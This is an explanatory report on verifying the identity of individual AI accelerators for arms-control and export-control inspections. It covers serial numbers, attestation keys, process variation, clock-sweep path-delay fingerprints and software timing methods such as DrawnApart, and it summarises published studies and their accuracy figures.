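# Identifying individual AI accelerators by their electrical fingerprints

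## What is an electrical fingerprint, and why would an inspector want one?

An electrical fingerprint is a set of measurements of a chip's electrical behaviour that can distinguish it from others of the same model. Two chips of the same design have the same circuits and run the same software, but their transistors differ slightly. As a result, signals take slightly different times to travel through each chip, the memory settles into different values when the power comes on, and the chips leak different amounts of current. Researchers have used such differences to recognise individual microcontrollers, programmable chips and consumer graphics cards. A few have begun to try the same on AI accelerators, the chips companies use to train and run AI models (mostly data-centre graphics processing units, or GPUs). Some governments and researchers want to use these fingerprints to keep track of where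 particular accelerators are.

Suppose a state has joined an agreement on AI development and has declared 20,000 accelerators, each with a serial number and a location. An inspector visits one of the declared data centres, picks a server and looks up the entry for its chip. The chip in the server is the right model and it works. The inspector has to decide whether it is the declared chip or a substitute.

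An inspector who only counts accelerators could not tell if a state showed the same thousand chips at one site on Monday and at another on Thursday, or if it swapped a chip that has monitoring hardware for one that doesn't. Although one working accelerator computes as well as another, the inspector needs to match each chip to its own entry in the record to catch either.

### Serial numbers and secret keys

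The easiest way to identify an accelerator is by its serial number, but the label can be removed. In a March 2026 press release, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that three men diverted American-made AI servers to China and staged thousands of non-working replicas for inspection where the real servers were supposed to be. Before a visit by the U.S. Department of Commerce, one of the men and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers and attach them to the replicas.

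Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, advise inspectors to check that the equipment runs, which exposes dummy servers, and to look for tampered labels. A working accelerator under another accelerator's label would pass the first check and, if the relabeling was done carefully, the second. Swapped labels matter more in another of their proposals, under which the U.S. government would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby embassy. The test is useful only if the inspector receives the chip they asked for, and Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner could strip the identifier from one chip and put it on another. Management software can also report a serial number, which is harder to alter than a sticker, but that software runs on a machine the inspected party controls.

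A secret key stored on the chip is a better way to identify it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's confidential-computing system, describes how Nvidia's GPUs use one. Each GPU leaves the factory with its own secret fused into the hardware and a matching certificate. When the GPU starts, code in read-only memory loads and authenticates the firmware, and the GPU combines its fused secret with measurements of that firmware to derive a second pair of keys. It uses the private key from this pair to sign a report on its own state. The inspector's computer can send a fresh random number to include in the report, check the signature, follow the certificates back to Nvidia, and compare the reported firmware with Nvidia's reference values. This procedure, called attestation, defeats relabelling because a different chip holds a different secret and cannot produce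 the signature. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, also treat the fused key as the basis of the GPU's identity. Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening chips by serial number first, then powering them on and confirming their identity by attestation.

Anyone who reads out a chip's key can load it into another device, which can then sign as the declared chip. The owner may have years to do this, and a laboratory if the owner is a state, while the inspector may have the accelerator only for an afternoon. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) point out that Nvidia did not design its system to withstand advanced physical attacks. They say that focused ion beams and laser scanning microscopes might recover a key, but do not claim that anyone has done this to an Nvidia GPU. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that some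 server processors keep the attestation key in main memory, where an attacker with physical access can extract it and forge reports.

Manufacturers and researchers often don't promise protection against physical attacks. After academics demonstrated a new physical attack on the memory bus of its processors, Intel (2025) maintained that such attacks were out of scope. *PAL*M* (2026), an attestation scheme for generative models that relies on Nvidia's H100, excludes the physical swapping of GPUs from the attacks it considers. This exclusion is reasonable for a cloud customer who trusts the data center's physical security, but an arms-control inspector needs to detect swaps.

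Attestation also depends on the manufacturer. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that Nvidia's scheme requires trust in the vendor's hierarchy of keys, and proposes timing effects on a consumer Blackwell card as an identity that needs no vendor key. This matters a good deal in an agreement between the United States and China, because whoever controls the vendor's signing keys could in principle certify a second device under the first one's name. A fingerprint that both parties measure for themselves would avoid that dependence.

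### What proposals for AI agreements require

Writers on AI agreements have mostly assumed that inspectors will be able to tell chips apart, and have spent less effort on how. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sketches a hypothetical treaty in which every AI chip has a unique identifier and an international body holds the declarations. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) also discusses unique chip identifiers and cites the International Atomic Energy Agency's uniquely numbered seals as a precedent. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities and would at first give inspectors continuing physical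 access to chips. That access, which remote schemes cannot rely on, would let an inspector attach instruments or run a test program.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, go furthest in treating chip identity as a separate component. They rate its feasibility "High" and estimate that it would take one to three years to design and implement. They also rate a registry of chip owners and locations "High", but estimate that it would take less than a year. They say a private key or a physically unclonable function might secure the identifier, and that basic serial numbers "are not adversarially robust".

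Scher and Thiergart use "high" to mean that they know of no major technological hurdle. All their estimates assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of September 2001, and they state low confidence in most of them. The adversary they consider is a state with physical access to the chips and possibly billions of dollars to spend on cheating. They doubt that the keys on existing chips are secure against such a state, and they think better-protected replacement chips would take at least two years to develop. Their estimate of one to three years is for chips to carry some unique identifier. Nobody has shown that an ordinary accelerator's electrical behaviour could serve as that identifier within the same period.

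Export control raises the same need. The Chip Security Act, a bill that passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026, would require location verification for exported AI chips. One way to verify location is to time a chip's replies to servers at known places. Tee and Happel observe that an owner could move the real chip and leave a decoy to answer, so an inspector can trust the location only as far as they can trust the identity of the device that replied.

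### Why two chips of one design differ

A transistor in a digital chip is a switch. Its threshold voltage is the gate voltage at which it begins to conduct, typically a few tenths of a volt in modern logic. The factory aims for a particular value, but each transistor misses it by a slightly different amount. Engineers call these differences process variation and divide them into a systematic part and a random part.

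Systematic variation follows a pattern. For example, a heating step may run hotter at the edge of a wafer than at the centre, or a polishing step may remove more material in one region. The electrical properties of nearby transistors then shift in the same direction, and chips from neighbouring positions come out partly alike. Random variation makes even adjacent transistors differ. Gate edges are rough at the scale of nanometres, the gate metal consists of grains with slightly different electrical properties, and the atoms added to tune the silicon land in different places each time.

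A standard formula, known as Pelgrom's law, gives the size of the random part. For two neighbouring transistors with gates of width *W* and length *L*, the standard deviation of the difference between their threshold voltages is approximately

σ(ΔV) = A / √(W × L)

where *A* is a constant of the manufacturing process. Quartering the gate area doubles the spread, so the smallest transistors on a chip, such as those in its memory cells, tend to differ most.

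A small change in threshold voltage has noticeable effects. A common approximation makes a logic gate's delay proportional to 1/(supply − threshold)^1.3. With a supply of 0.80 volts and a threshold of 0.30 volts, raising the threshold by 10 millivolts therefore slows the gate by about 2.7%. Leakage, the current that flows through a transistor when it is nominally off, changes more. If it changes tenfold for every 80 millivolts of threshold, a usual figure at room temperature, the same 10 millivolts reduces it by about a quarter.

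Across a whole chip, however, much of the random variation averages out. If the delay of a single gate varies randomly by 3%, the total delay through 100 gates varies by only 0.3%, because the independent deviations partly cancel. Systematic variation does not cancel this way, because nearby gates share it. A data-centre GPU has tens of billions of transistors, so its total leakage reflects mostly systematic variation, which a chip from the next position on the wafer may share. A fingerprint made of one chip-wide number will therefore separate some pairs of chips but not others. Many local measurements, each covering few transistors, retain more of the random variation, but each is harder to take and more exposed to noise.

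### Fingerprints and physically unclonable functions

Chip designers have long exploited process variation through physically unclonable functions (PUFs), which are physical sources of chip-specific responses. A designed-in PUF is a circuit added for this purpose, such as a row of identically designed oscillators whose frequencies the chip compares in neighbouring pairs. Temperature and systematic variation shift both frequencies in a pair by nearly the same amount, so the comparison removes most of their influence and leaves the random difference. An intrinsic PUF uses parts the chip already has, such as its SRAM, the fast on-chip memory whose cells settle to 0 or 1 when power is applied. PUFs are called unclonable because even the factory cannot deliberately produce a second chip with the same random deviations, although someone may still be able to predict or imitate the responses.

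An electrical fingerprint requires nothing from the chip's designer. It may use an intrinsic PUF, or it may use delays, power draw or electromagnetic emissions that an instrument picks up from outside. However, the circuits were not designed to suppress temperature effects or make the responses easy to read. Fingerprinting is still attractive because millions of accelerators already in use have no PUF for inspectors. Scher and Thiergart estimate that any approach requiring newly fabricated accelerators would take more than a year, plus design time, to reach a large part of the world's computing stock.

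| Means of identification | What the inspector checks | What a cheat has to do | What must exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial number | A label, or a number that software reports | Move the label or falsify the report | A list of numbers |
| Secret key | A signature made with the key | Extract the key, or get a false certificate | A key and certificate from the factory |
| Designed-in PUF | Responses of a circuit added for the purpose | Predict or imitate the responses | A suitable chip design and an enrollment record |
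| Electrical fingerprint | Measurements of the chip's ordinary parts | Find or build something that measures alike | An enrollment record |

### Enrollment, distances and errors

Identifying a chip by its fingerprint requires an earlier fingerprint to compare it with. At enrollment, someone measures the chip for the first time and stores the result in an enrollment record, along with the measurement conditions, such as temperature, supply voltage and software version. Tee and Happel would enroll chips before sale, while the manufacturer still has them. An accelerator sold years ago could be enrolled at an inspector's first visit, but a later match would then show only that the chip is the one measured at that visit, not that it is the one the manufacturer originally shipped.

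At the next inspection the inspector measures again and computes a distance between the new fingerprint and the record. If the fingerprint is a list of numbers, a simple choice is to subtract the lists entry by entry and add up the absolute differences:

d(x, y) = |x₁ − y₁| + |x₂ − y₂| + … + |xₙ − yₙ|

Tee and Happel use this formula. For a pattern of zeros and ones, it counts the bits that differ. Two measurements of one chip never agree exactly, because of noise and changed conditions. The distance between them is called the within-chip distance, and the distance between measurements of two different chips of the same model is called the between-chip distance. A fingerprint is useful when the within-chip distances are reliably smaller than the between-chip distances.

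The inspector can then do verification, a one-to-one test of whether a chip is the one declared for its server, or identification, a one-to-many test of which enrolled chip it is. Verification needs an acceptance threshold, the largest distance between the chip's fingerprint and the recorded one at which the inspector still accepts the chip. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between a chip and its own record that the inspector rejects, and the false match rate is the share of comparisons between a chip and another chip's record that the inspector accepts.

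The invented distances below show how the two rates depend on the threshold. An inspector has enrolled five chips, A to E, and later measures each one again. Each row is a new measurement, and each column is an enrollment record.

| New measurement | Record A | Record B | Record C | Record D | Record E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip A | **3** | 14 | 11 | 9 | 16 |
| Chip B | 13 | **2** | 12 | 15 | 10 |
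| Chip C | 12 | 11 | **5** | 7 | 14 |
| Chip D | 10 | 16 | 6 | **8** | 13 |
| Chip E | 15 | 9 | 13 | 12 | **4** |

The five numbers in bold are within-chip distances, and the other twenty are between-chip distances. If the inspector accepts distances up to 5, no chip passes as another, but chip D fails against its own record. The false match rate is then 0 in 20 and the false non-match rate is 1 in 5. Raising the threshold to 8 lets chip D pass, but it also lets chips C and D pass as each other, so the false match rate rises to 2 in 20. At a threshold of 10, the false match rate reaches 6 in 20, while the false non-match rate stays at 0. No threshold removes both errors, because chip D is now closer to C's record than to its own. For the same reason, an inspector who matched each chip to its nearest record would identify four correctly and misidentify D.

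The right threshold depends on the consequences of each error. A false non-match leads inspectors to accuse a state that has done nothing wrong, and in a data centre with thousands of chips, even a low rate of these errors would produce such accusations regularly. A false match lets a substitute through. The false match rate applies to substitutes picked without regard to their fingerprints, so a cheat who can search a large stock for a close match, or imitate the enrolled chip outright, would succeed more often.

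Published accuracy figures do not always show how well a test would detect a substituted chip. Tee and Happel ran a timing-based test program on 24 Nvidia H200 data-centre GPUs rented through a cloud service. A single new run identified the right GPU in 98.8% of cases, and the better of two runs did so in every case. However, all 24 GPUs already had records, and the nearest record was always taken as the answer. An inspector who suspects a substitution has to allow for a chip that has no record, and the accuracy figure does not measure how often a 25th H200 would have come close enough to an existing record to pass.

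## How do signal delays differ between chips, and how can they be measured directly?

A logic gate passes a signal on by charging or discharging the wires and transistors connected to its output. The time this takes is the charge that has to move divided by the current the gate can supply. The charge is proportional to the supply voltage *V*. The current grows roughly as a power of the amount by which *V* exceeds the threshold voltage *Vth*. The gate's delay *t* therefore follows the approximation

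t ∝ V / (V − Vth)^α

The exponent α was close to 2 for the long transistors of older processes and is nearer 1.3 for modern short ones.

With an illustrative supply of 0.75 volts, a threshold of 0.30 volts and an α of 1.3, a 10-millivolt rise in the threshold slows a gate by about 3%. The same rise slows it by about 1.9% at a supply of 1.0 volt and about 4.5% at 0.60 volts, so chips differ more in speed at low voltage.

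A measurement usually covers a path, the chain of gates a signal travels through between one clock tick and the next. If a path has 20 gates and each gate's delay varies independently by 3%, the path's total delay varies by 3%/√20, or about 0.7%. At an illustrative 15 picoseconds per gate, the path takes 300 picoseconds and the typical deviation is about 2 picoseconds.

Conditions during measurement can easily hide a deviation of 0.7%. With the same illustrative numbers, a 10-millivolt drop in the supply voltage slows every gate by about 1.6%. Because the drop slows all the paths on the chip by nearly the same proportion, an inspector can remove most of the effect by comparing the paths' delays with one another.

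### Shortening the clock until a path fails

At normal clock speeds, fast and slow chips compute the same results in the same number of clock cycles, because designers allow enough time between ticks for a signal to travel the slowest path. Measuring a path's delay requires running the clock too fast for its signal to arrive before the next tick.

Manufacturers build most of what this requires into their chips for factory testing. Each path starts and ends at a flip-flop, a small circuit that stores one bit and updates it when the clock ticks. In test mode the flip-flops link up into a long line, the scan chain, through which a tester can push in any pattern of zeros and ones and later pull out the results. The measurement then has five steps:

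1. Shift a chosen pattern into the flip-flops through the scan chain, at a slow and safe speed.
2. Give one clock tick that makes the flip-flop at the start of the path change, say from 0 to 1. This launches a transition along the path.
3. Give a second tick after a time *T*. The flip-flop at the end of the path stores whatever value has reached it.
4. Shift the stored values out and compare them with the correct ones.
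5. Shorten *T* a little and repeat, until the flip-flop stores the wrong value because the transition arrived too late.

Suppose a path gives the right value at 6.0 nanoseconds and the wrong one at 5.8. Its delay, including the time the flip-flop needs to register its input, lies between the two. The step size limits the precision, so a path that takes 5.85 nanoseconds on one chip and 5.95 on another gets the same entry for both. A single pattern launches transitions along many paths at once, and each flip-flop records its own result, so a few dozen patterns can yield hundreds of delays, which together form the chip's fingerprint.

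Tehranipoor (2015), in *Design-for-Hardware-Trust Techniques, Detection Strategies and Metrics for Hardware Trojans*, calls the procedure clock sweeping and points out that manufacturers already do much the same to sort chips by speed. His group tried it on 44 Xilinx Spartan-3E chips made in a 90-nanometre process. These are field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), whose logic the user configures after manufacture. The group swept the clock period from 9.4 nanoseconds, the circuit's working speed, down to 5 nanoseconds in steps of 200 picoseconds, and measured three times at each step to reduce noise. The 80 patterns and 145 flip-flops gave 11,600 combinations. The group discarded most of them because the pattern exercised no path, or only one too short to fail at 5 nanoseconds, and kept 786 delays per chip.

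Short paths are generally hard to measure, because the clock generator and the chip's power limit cap the clock frequency a sweep can reach. For a simulated benchmark circuit, Tehranipoor estimated that paths at least 0.9 times as long as the longest one passed through about 49% of the circuit's gate outputs. A sweep down to half the longest path's delay would cover about 79%. Incomplete coverage matters a great deal to someone searching a whole chip for tampering, but an inspector who wants to recognise the chip needs only enough paths to tell it from others.

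*A Physical Layer Analysis of Entropy in Delay-Based PUFs Implemented on FPGAs* (2024) notes that most techniques for measuring how process variation affects delay use ring oscillators, and describes launch-and-capture measurement as the alternative. A ring oscillator is a loop containing an odd number of inverting gates. Its output keeps flipping between 0 and 1, and counting the flips gives the delay around the loop. Users can configure a ring oscillator on an FPGA but cannot add one to a finished GPU.

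In *Practical measurements of data path delays for IP authentication & integrity verification*, Exurville, Fournier and colleagues (2013) instead injected clock glitches into an encryption circuit on a real FPGA. Each glitch shortens one clock cycle while the circuit is working, and an output bit is wrong if its signal arrives late. They used these errors to obtain a delay for each bit, and also studied how the delays varied between chips. The method is attractive because the errors appear in the circuit's ordinary output, but the experimenter still has to control the clock.

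### Tampered chips and used chips

Most research on path-delay fingerprints has been about detecting hardware Trojans, which are malicious circuits added to a chip during manufacture. The added circuitry delays signals on the paths it connects to, so a tampered chip may be detectable even when the Trojan is dormant.

*Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint* (Jin and Makris, 2008) tested its method entirely in simulation. The study simulated 990 genuine chips with a small encryption circuit, equivalent to 3,147 simple logic gates in a 130-nanometre process, and randomly varied their delay parameters by up to 7.5% either way. It also simulated 800 tampered chips, 200 for each of four Trojans. Timing 64 outputs for each of 163 test patterns gave 10,432 delays per chip.

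To make the delay data manageable, Jin and Makris grouped the delays by output and reduced each of the 64 groups to three numbers, so each chip was a point in each of 64 three-dimensional spaces. In each space they drew the convex hull of the genuine chips, the smallest convex shape containing all their points. They treated a chip as suspect if it lay far outside at least one of the 64 hulls.

Three of the Trojans were identical comparators placed at different positions. Each took up 0.13% of the circuit's area and inserted a gate directly into a signal's path, and the method detected all 600 chips that carried one. The fourth was a counter that took up 0.76% of the area. It only tapped a signal, slowing it slightly by adding electrical load, and the method detected 36% of the chips that carried it. Where a Trojan connected evidently mattered more than its size. All 990 genuine chips were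 used to draw the hulls, so none were left to test how often the method would flag an untampered chip.

Tehranipoor's FPGA experiment had the same purpose and used real chips. Of the 44 chips, 32 had the original circuit and 12 had a tampered one. For both Trojans tested, all 12 tampered chips fell outside the hull of the 32 clean ones. His group chose Trojans that inserted a gate into a path because the 200-picosecond step was too coarse to reveal one that only tapped a signal. In simulations with a 10-picosecond step, the group detected five of six Trojans every time and the other, which lay on a single tested path, in 64% of cases.

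Path delay can also show that a chip sold as new has already been used. Voltage and heat gradually raise the threshold voltage, which slows the gate, as the formula above shows. A single slow path is weak evidence of use, because it may have been slow when the chip was made. *A Statistical and Circuit Based Technique for Counterfeit Detection in Existing ICs* therefore compares the delays of two or more paths that age at different rates, and reports over 97% correct predictions in simulation. Zhang, Xiao and Tehranipoor (2012), in *Path-delay fingerprinting for identification of recovered ICs*, also used statistics to separate ageing from process variation, in simulated 45-nanometre benchmark circuits.

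In *Recycled FPGA Detection Using Exhaustive LUT Path Delay Characterization and Voltage Scaling*, Alam, Tehranipoor and Forte (2019) configured 350 ring oscillators, each with 32 selectable paths, on real Spartan-6 FPGAs. They artificially aged some of the chips at 125 °C and 1.6 volts, and estimated that 16 hours of this treatment equals 92 days of ordinary use. They examined 18 unused cases and 40 aged ones. At the normal supply of 1.2 volts, a classifier trained on 15 unused chips detected 65% of the chips aged for 8 hours and 90% of those aged for 16 hours. It missed every chip aged for 4 hours. It accepted all the unused chips, but at most three of those were outside its training set.

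Raising the supply voltage to 1.3 or 1.4 volts improved detection enough for the classifier to catch most of the chips aged for 16 hours. Alam and colleagues attribute this to lower noise, because delay became less sensitive to small changes in supply voltage. Their measure of this sensitivity fell from 12.87 at 1.15 volts to 5.58 at 1.40 volts. Lowering the voltage increases both the differences between chips and the noise, so an inspector would have to find the best voltage by experiment.

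Recognising a tampered or used chip is a different task from recognising one individual chip. A Trojan detector has to accept every genuine chip, so its designers treat the differences between genuine chips as noise and set the boundary wide enough to include them all. An inspector checking a chip against its enrollment record uses those same differences as the fingerprint. Alam and colleagues trained their classifier on the average and the shape of the distribution of path frequencies, which two chips can share even if different paths are slow on each. Their success also counts somewhat against identification, because a few months of use changed the delays noticeably, and a chip that had aged this way would match its enrollment record less closely.

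Jin and Makris simulated each chip with its own altered library, a file that describes the speed of each type of gate. Two gates of the same type on one chip probably shared the same deviation, so the simulations largely lacked the random differences between neighbouring gates, which would best separate chips from the same part of a wafer.

### From detection to identification

A few researchers have applied the same measurements to individual chips. In *A zero-overhead IC identification technique using clock sweeping and path delay analysis*, Tuzzio, Xiao and colleagues (2012) proposed using clock sweeping to identify chips without adding a circuit to them. Of these proposals, theirs is the closest to what an arms-control inspector would want.

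Zheng, Krishna and Bhunia (2013) simplified the measurement to a single clock period in *ScanPUF*. They load alternating zeros and ones into the scan chain, so every flip-flop must change at the next tick, and then make one cycle about as long as the typical delay between neighbouring flip-flops. If the cycle lasts 1 nanosecond, a connection that takes 0.8 nanoseconds delivers its new value in time and gives a 1, while one that takes 1.2 nanoseconds gives a 0. Repeating this along the chain produces a string of bits that depends on the chip's variation.

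In simulations of ScanPUF on 1,000 chips in a 45-nanometre process, two chips' 128-bit strings differed on average in 49.9% of their bits, about as much as two random strings would. When Zheng and colleagues lowered the supply from 1.0 to 0.8 volts, 18% of a chip's own bits flipped, which is a large change but still well below the typical difference between chips. In their FPGA test, the differences between chips varied widely, which they attributed to variation in the delay lines that set the length of the cycle. ScanPUF uses the existing scan chain but also needs a small extra circuit to produce that cycle, so it must be partly designed into the chip, and an accelerator already in a data centre would not have it.

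| Study | Hardware | Chips | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Makris | Encryption circuit, 130 nm | 990 genuine and 800 tampered, simulated | Find added circuitry | 100% of Trojans inserted in a path, 36% of those attached to one |
| Tehranipoor | Spartan-3E FPGAs, 90 nm | 32 clean and 12 tampered, real | Find added circuitry | 100% for two Trojans |
| Alam and colleagues | Spartan-6 FPGAs, 45 nm | 18 unused and 40 aged cases, real | Recognise used chips | 90% after 16 hours of artificial ageing, at normal voltage |
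| Zheng and colleagues | Scan-chain circuit, 45 nm | 1,000, simulated | Tell individual chips apart | Mean between-chip distance of 49.9% of bits |

### Reading a GPU's errors from software

If a GPU can be pushed into making errors, those errors might reveal its slow paths without a scan chain. Li, Fu and Luo (2015) proposed using a general-purpose GPU's existing hardware to generate a stable, device-specific string of bits. In *G-PUF*, Forlin, Husemann and colleagues (2020) built an intrinsic PUF from a GPU's errors, entirely in software written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform.

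Lowering the supply voltage while holding the clock steady can provoke errors. Gates slow down, and the slowest paths miss the clock tick first, much as they do in a clock sweep. If G-PUF's errors arise this way, their pattern depends on path delays, but the paper's abstract does not specify the method. It also does not give the number or model of the GPUs.

The abstract reports a uniformity of 55.61% and a reliability of 90.09%, which Forlin and colleagues consider comparable to the figures for memory-based PUFs. Uniformity normally means the share of ones in a response, ideally 50%. Reliability normally means the share of bits that stay the same across repeated measurements of one chip, so 90.09% corresponds to an average within-chip distance of about 10% of the bits.

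G-PUF's published figures suggest that a GPU's errors are fairly repeatable, but they don't show that the errors identify the GPU, because the abstract gives no between-chip distance. If the responses of two GPUs were independent and had the reported share of ones, they would differ in about 49% of their bits, which would be easy to tell apart from a within-chip distance of 10%. However, the responses may not be independent, because all GPUs of one model have the same design and therefore largely the same longest paths. If those paths fail first on every chip, the errors will appear in much the same places, and the between-chip distance could be far below 49%.

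### What access would an inspector need?

An inspector would need access to a data-centre GPU's test mode to sweep its clock. Manufacturers commonly lock or disable scan access on the chips they sell because it exposes the contents of the chip's flip-flops, which can include secret keys and customers' data. Restoring scan access for inspectors could weaken the protection of the key that attestation relies on. The owner would also have to trust that the inspector could not read out a model or its data, so the accelerator would have to stop work and clear its memory first.

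The inspector would then need test patterns. Jin and Makris generated theirs with a commercial tool from the netlist, the complete list of a circuit's gates and connections, which a GPU manufacturer would be very reluctant to hand over. Identification may not require the netlist. An inspector could load arbitrary patterns, record the chip's responses at a slow clock, and treat those as the correct values when speeding the clock up. They would not know which paths they were timing, but they would only have to time the same ones at the next visit. Tehranipoor's group obtained 786 usable delays from 80 patterns picked at random, although it picked them from a larger set generated in the usual way. Even with arbitrary patterns, the inspector would need the manufacturer's instructions for entering test mode and operating the scan chains.

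Controlling the clock is likely to be harder. On a GPU running at 1.5 gigahertz, a change of 15 megahertz alters the clock period by about 6.6 picoseconds. With random variation of 0.7%, the delay of a path that nearly fills the period would typically deviate by less than 5 picoseconds, so 15-megahertz steps would often give two chips the same reading. The inspector would also have to run the GPU above its rated clock without its power management raising the supply voltage, because a higher voltage speeds up the paths and hides the failure. Software available to ordinary users does not normally allow this much control.

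A manufacturer already has the test modes, patterns and equipment, and could supply them. It could also record path delays during factory testing to use later as enrollment records. But the inspecting state would then depend on the manufacturer for the means to read the fingerprint, much as it does with attestation. Without the manufacturer's help, an inspector would have to rely on what ordinary programs can measure on a GPU, such as how long they take to run.

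## Can a program running on a GPU recognise that individual GPU?

In several experiments, an ordinary program has picked out the right GPU from a group of the same model that it had measured before, usually between 4 and 24 GPUs. The program either gives a long calculation to one part of the GPU at a time and records how long each part takes, or makes all the parts compete for one memory location and records the order in which they reach it. It cannot time individual paths as a clock sweep does, but an inspector could run it without opening the server or using the chip's test mode. Most of the GPUs in the experiments were in desktop computers and phones, and only one experiment tried to tell apart data-centre GPUs of the same model. The researchers do not know what makes the timings differ, so it is hard to predict how well the method would work on thousands of accelerators.

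### Timing one execution unit at a time

Laor, Mehanna and colleagues (2022), in *DRAWNAPART*, wanted to know whether a website could recognise a visitor's computer among others with identical hardware and software. A web page cannot read a GPU's serial number, but it can make the GPU draw through WebGL, a standard interface for 3D graphics in browsers. The GPU divides the drawing among its execution units, the repeated blocks that do the arithmetic, which play roughly the part that SMs play in an Nvidia GPU. The team's program, DrawnApart, uses this division of work in four steps:

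1. Ask the GPU to draw a set of points at once. The graphics software hands the points to execution units in a mostly predictable order, so a given point tends to go to the same unit each time.
2. Make the unit that handles one chosen point do a long calculation, built from an operation such as multiplication or the hyperbolic sine. The other units return a fixed position and finish almost at once.
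3. Time the whole drawing. It ends when the last unit finishes, so the total is nearly equal to the time the chosen unit took.
4. Move the long calculation to another point and repeat. The list of times is the fingerprint.

On computers with Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, the program stalled each of 16 points 11 times, which gave 176 timings per fingerprint. A faster variant draws to a hidden canvas and stalls every combination of points, so 10 points give 1,024 (2¹⁰) measurements. Stalling points in combination also shows how much the units slow one another down when several need the same circuit.

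The laboratory test covered 88 devices in nine classes. Devices in each class had the same or nearly the same hardware. For each class, Laor and colleagues trained a classifier on fingerprints from every device, then tested whether it could identify which device had produced a new fingerprint. The table lists the best accuracy for each class alongside that of random guessing.

| Device | GPU | Devices | Best accuracy | Chance |
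|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel i5-3470 (Ivy Bridge) | Intel HD 2500, integrated | 10 | 93.0% | 10.0% |
| Intel i5-4590 (Haswell) | Intel HD 4600, integrated | 23 | 63.7% | 4.3% |
| Intel i5-8500 (Coffee Lake) | Intel UHD 630, integrated | 15 | 55.5% | 6.7% |
| Intel i5-10500 (Comet Lake) | Nvidia GTX 1650 card | 10 | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| Apple Mac mini | Apple M1, integrated | 4 | 73.1% | 25.0% |
| Samsung Galaxy S8 | Mali-G71 | 6 | 36.7% | 16.7% |
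| Samsung Galaxy S9 | Mali-G72 | 6 | 54.3% | 16.7% |
| Samsung Galaxy S10 | Mali-G76 | 8 | 54.1% | 12.5% |
| Samsung Galaxy S20 | Mali-G77 | 6 | 92.7% | 16.7% |

The GTX 1650, a consumer graphics card, is the closest of these to an AI accelerator. Its 95.8% came from a timer on the GPU, compared with 70.0% from a timer on the computer's main processor. On the Haswell machines, the main processor's timer did better, at 63.7% against 15.2% for the GPU's. The team picked the best settings for each class, so the figures show roughly how well the method can do rather than what to expect on a new model. For comparison, two existing tools that identify browsers by their settings gave all 23 Haswell machines the same fingerprint.

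The classifier needed about 500 fingerprints from each device to reach its best accuracy. Each fingerprint takes about two seconds to collect at the most accurate settings, so collecting 500 takes about 17 minutes per device, which would be practical at enrollment.

To check that the classifier was recognising GPUs rather than computers, Laor and colleagues swapped the hard drives of two Ivy Bridge machines. The classifier still identified each machine correctly. They then put the drives back and swapped the processors, which have the GPU built in, and the classifier identified each machine as the one its processor had come from. The test used only two machines, but the result makes it unlikely that the differences came mainly from the hard drive, the motherboard, the memory modules or the cooling.

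Browsers also make the method less accurate, because they deliberately reduce the precision of their clocks to protect users from other attacks. Chrome adds a random error of up to 100 microseconds. *DrawnApart* (2026), an extended version of the study by Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, simulated larger errors on the Haswell data. Accuracy fell from 63.5% at the usual level of error to 37.6% at 300 microseconds. An inspector's program would run directly on the server with an exact timer, so it might be more accurate than a web page on the same GPU.

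### Matching devices in everyday use

Laor and colleagues also collected fingerprints from 2,550 volunteers' devices over seven months, using a browser extension that ran every four hours. The devices had many different GPU models, and more than 90% reported the same GPU description as at least one other device in the set. The team trained a neural network, rather than a classifier for each model, to turn every fingerprint into a point in space so that fingerprints from the same device lie close together. The program then matches a new fingerprint to the nearest one on record.

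When the record held only the first collection from each device, the nearest match was the right device 5.4% of the time, compared with 0.05% by chance. Storing the first ten collections raised this to 9.2%. Accuracy reached 23.3% when the team shuffled all the fingerprints from the same period, put 80% of them on record and tested the rest. A test fingerprint then often had a record from the same device taken within a few hours of it. An inspector would have only older records, as in the 5.4% test.

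The field test was otherwise much harder than an inspection would be. People were using the computers, the program had to run unnoticed, and it used one type of calculation for every GPU model. An inspector could stop other work on the accelerator and tune the program to its model. But the field test was easier in one way, because recognising a GPU's model could rule out most of the 2,550 devices. Recognising the model would not narrow the search in a data centre full of H200s.

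Laor and colleagues found that two fingerprints less than a certain distance apart almost always came from the same device. A strict acceptance threshold would therefore produce few false matches, but it would also reject many genuine devices. The team did not rely on distance alone for tracking, because a small percentage of different devices also had fingerprints close together, which could lead to too many false links.

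### Racing for a shared counter

A program can avoid timers by making parts of the GPU race each other. A GPU runs many threads at once, each carrying out the same instructions. When threads need to take turns, programmers use a lock that only one thread can hold at a time. In an early version of the idea, Laor and colleagues had all the threads try to take one lock and recorded the order in which they succeeded. This identified the ten Ivy Bridge machines with 98% accuracy in 150 milliseconds, compared with about 8 seconds for the earlier drawing method. This version relied on an experimental browser feature that the team had to switch on by hand.

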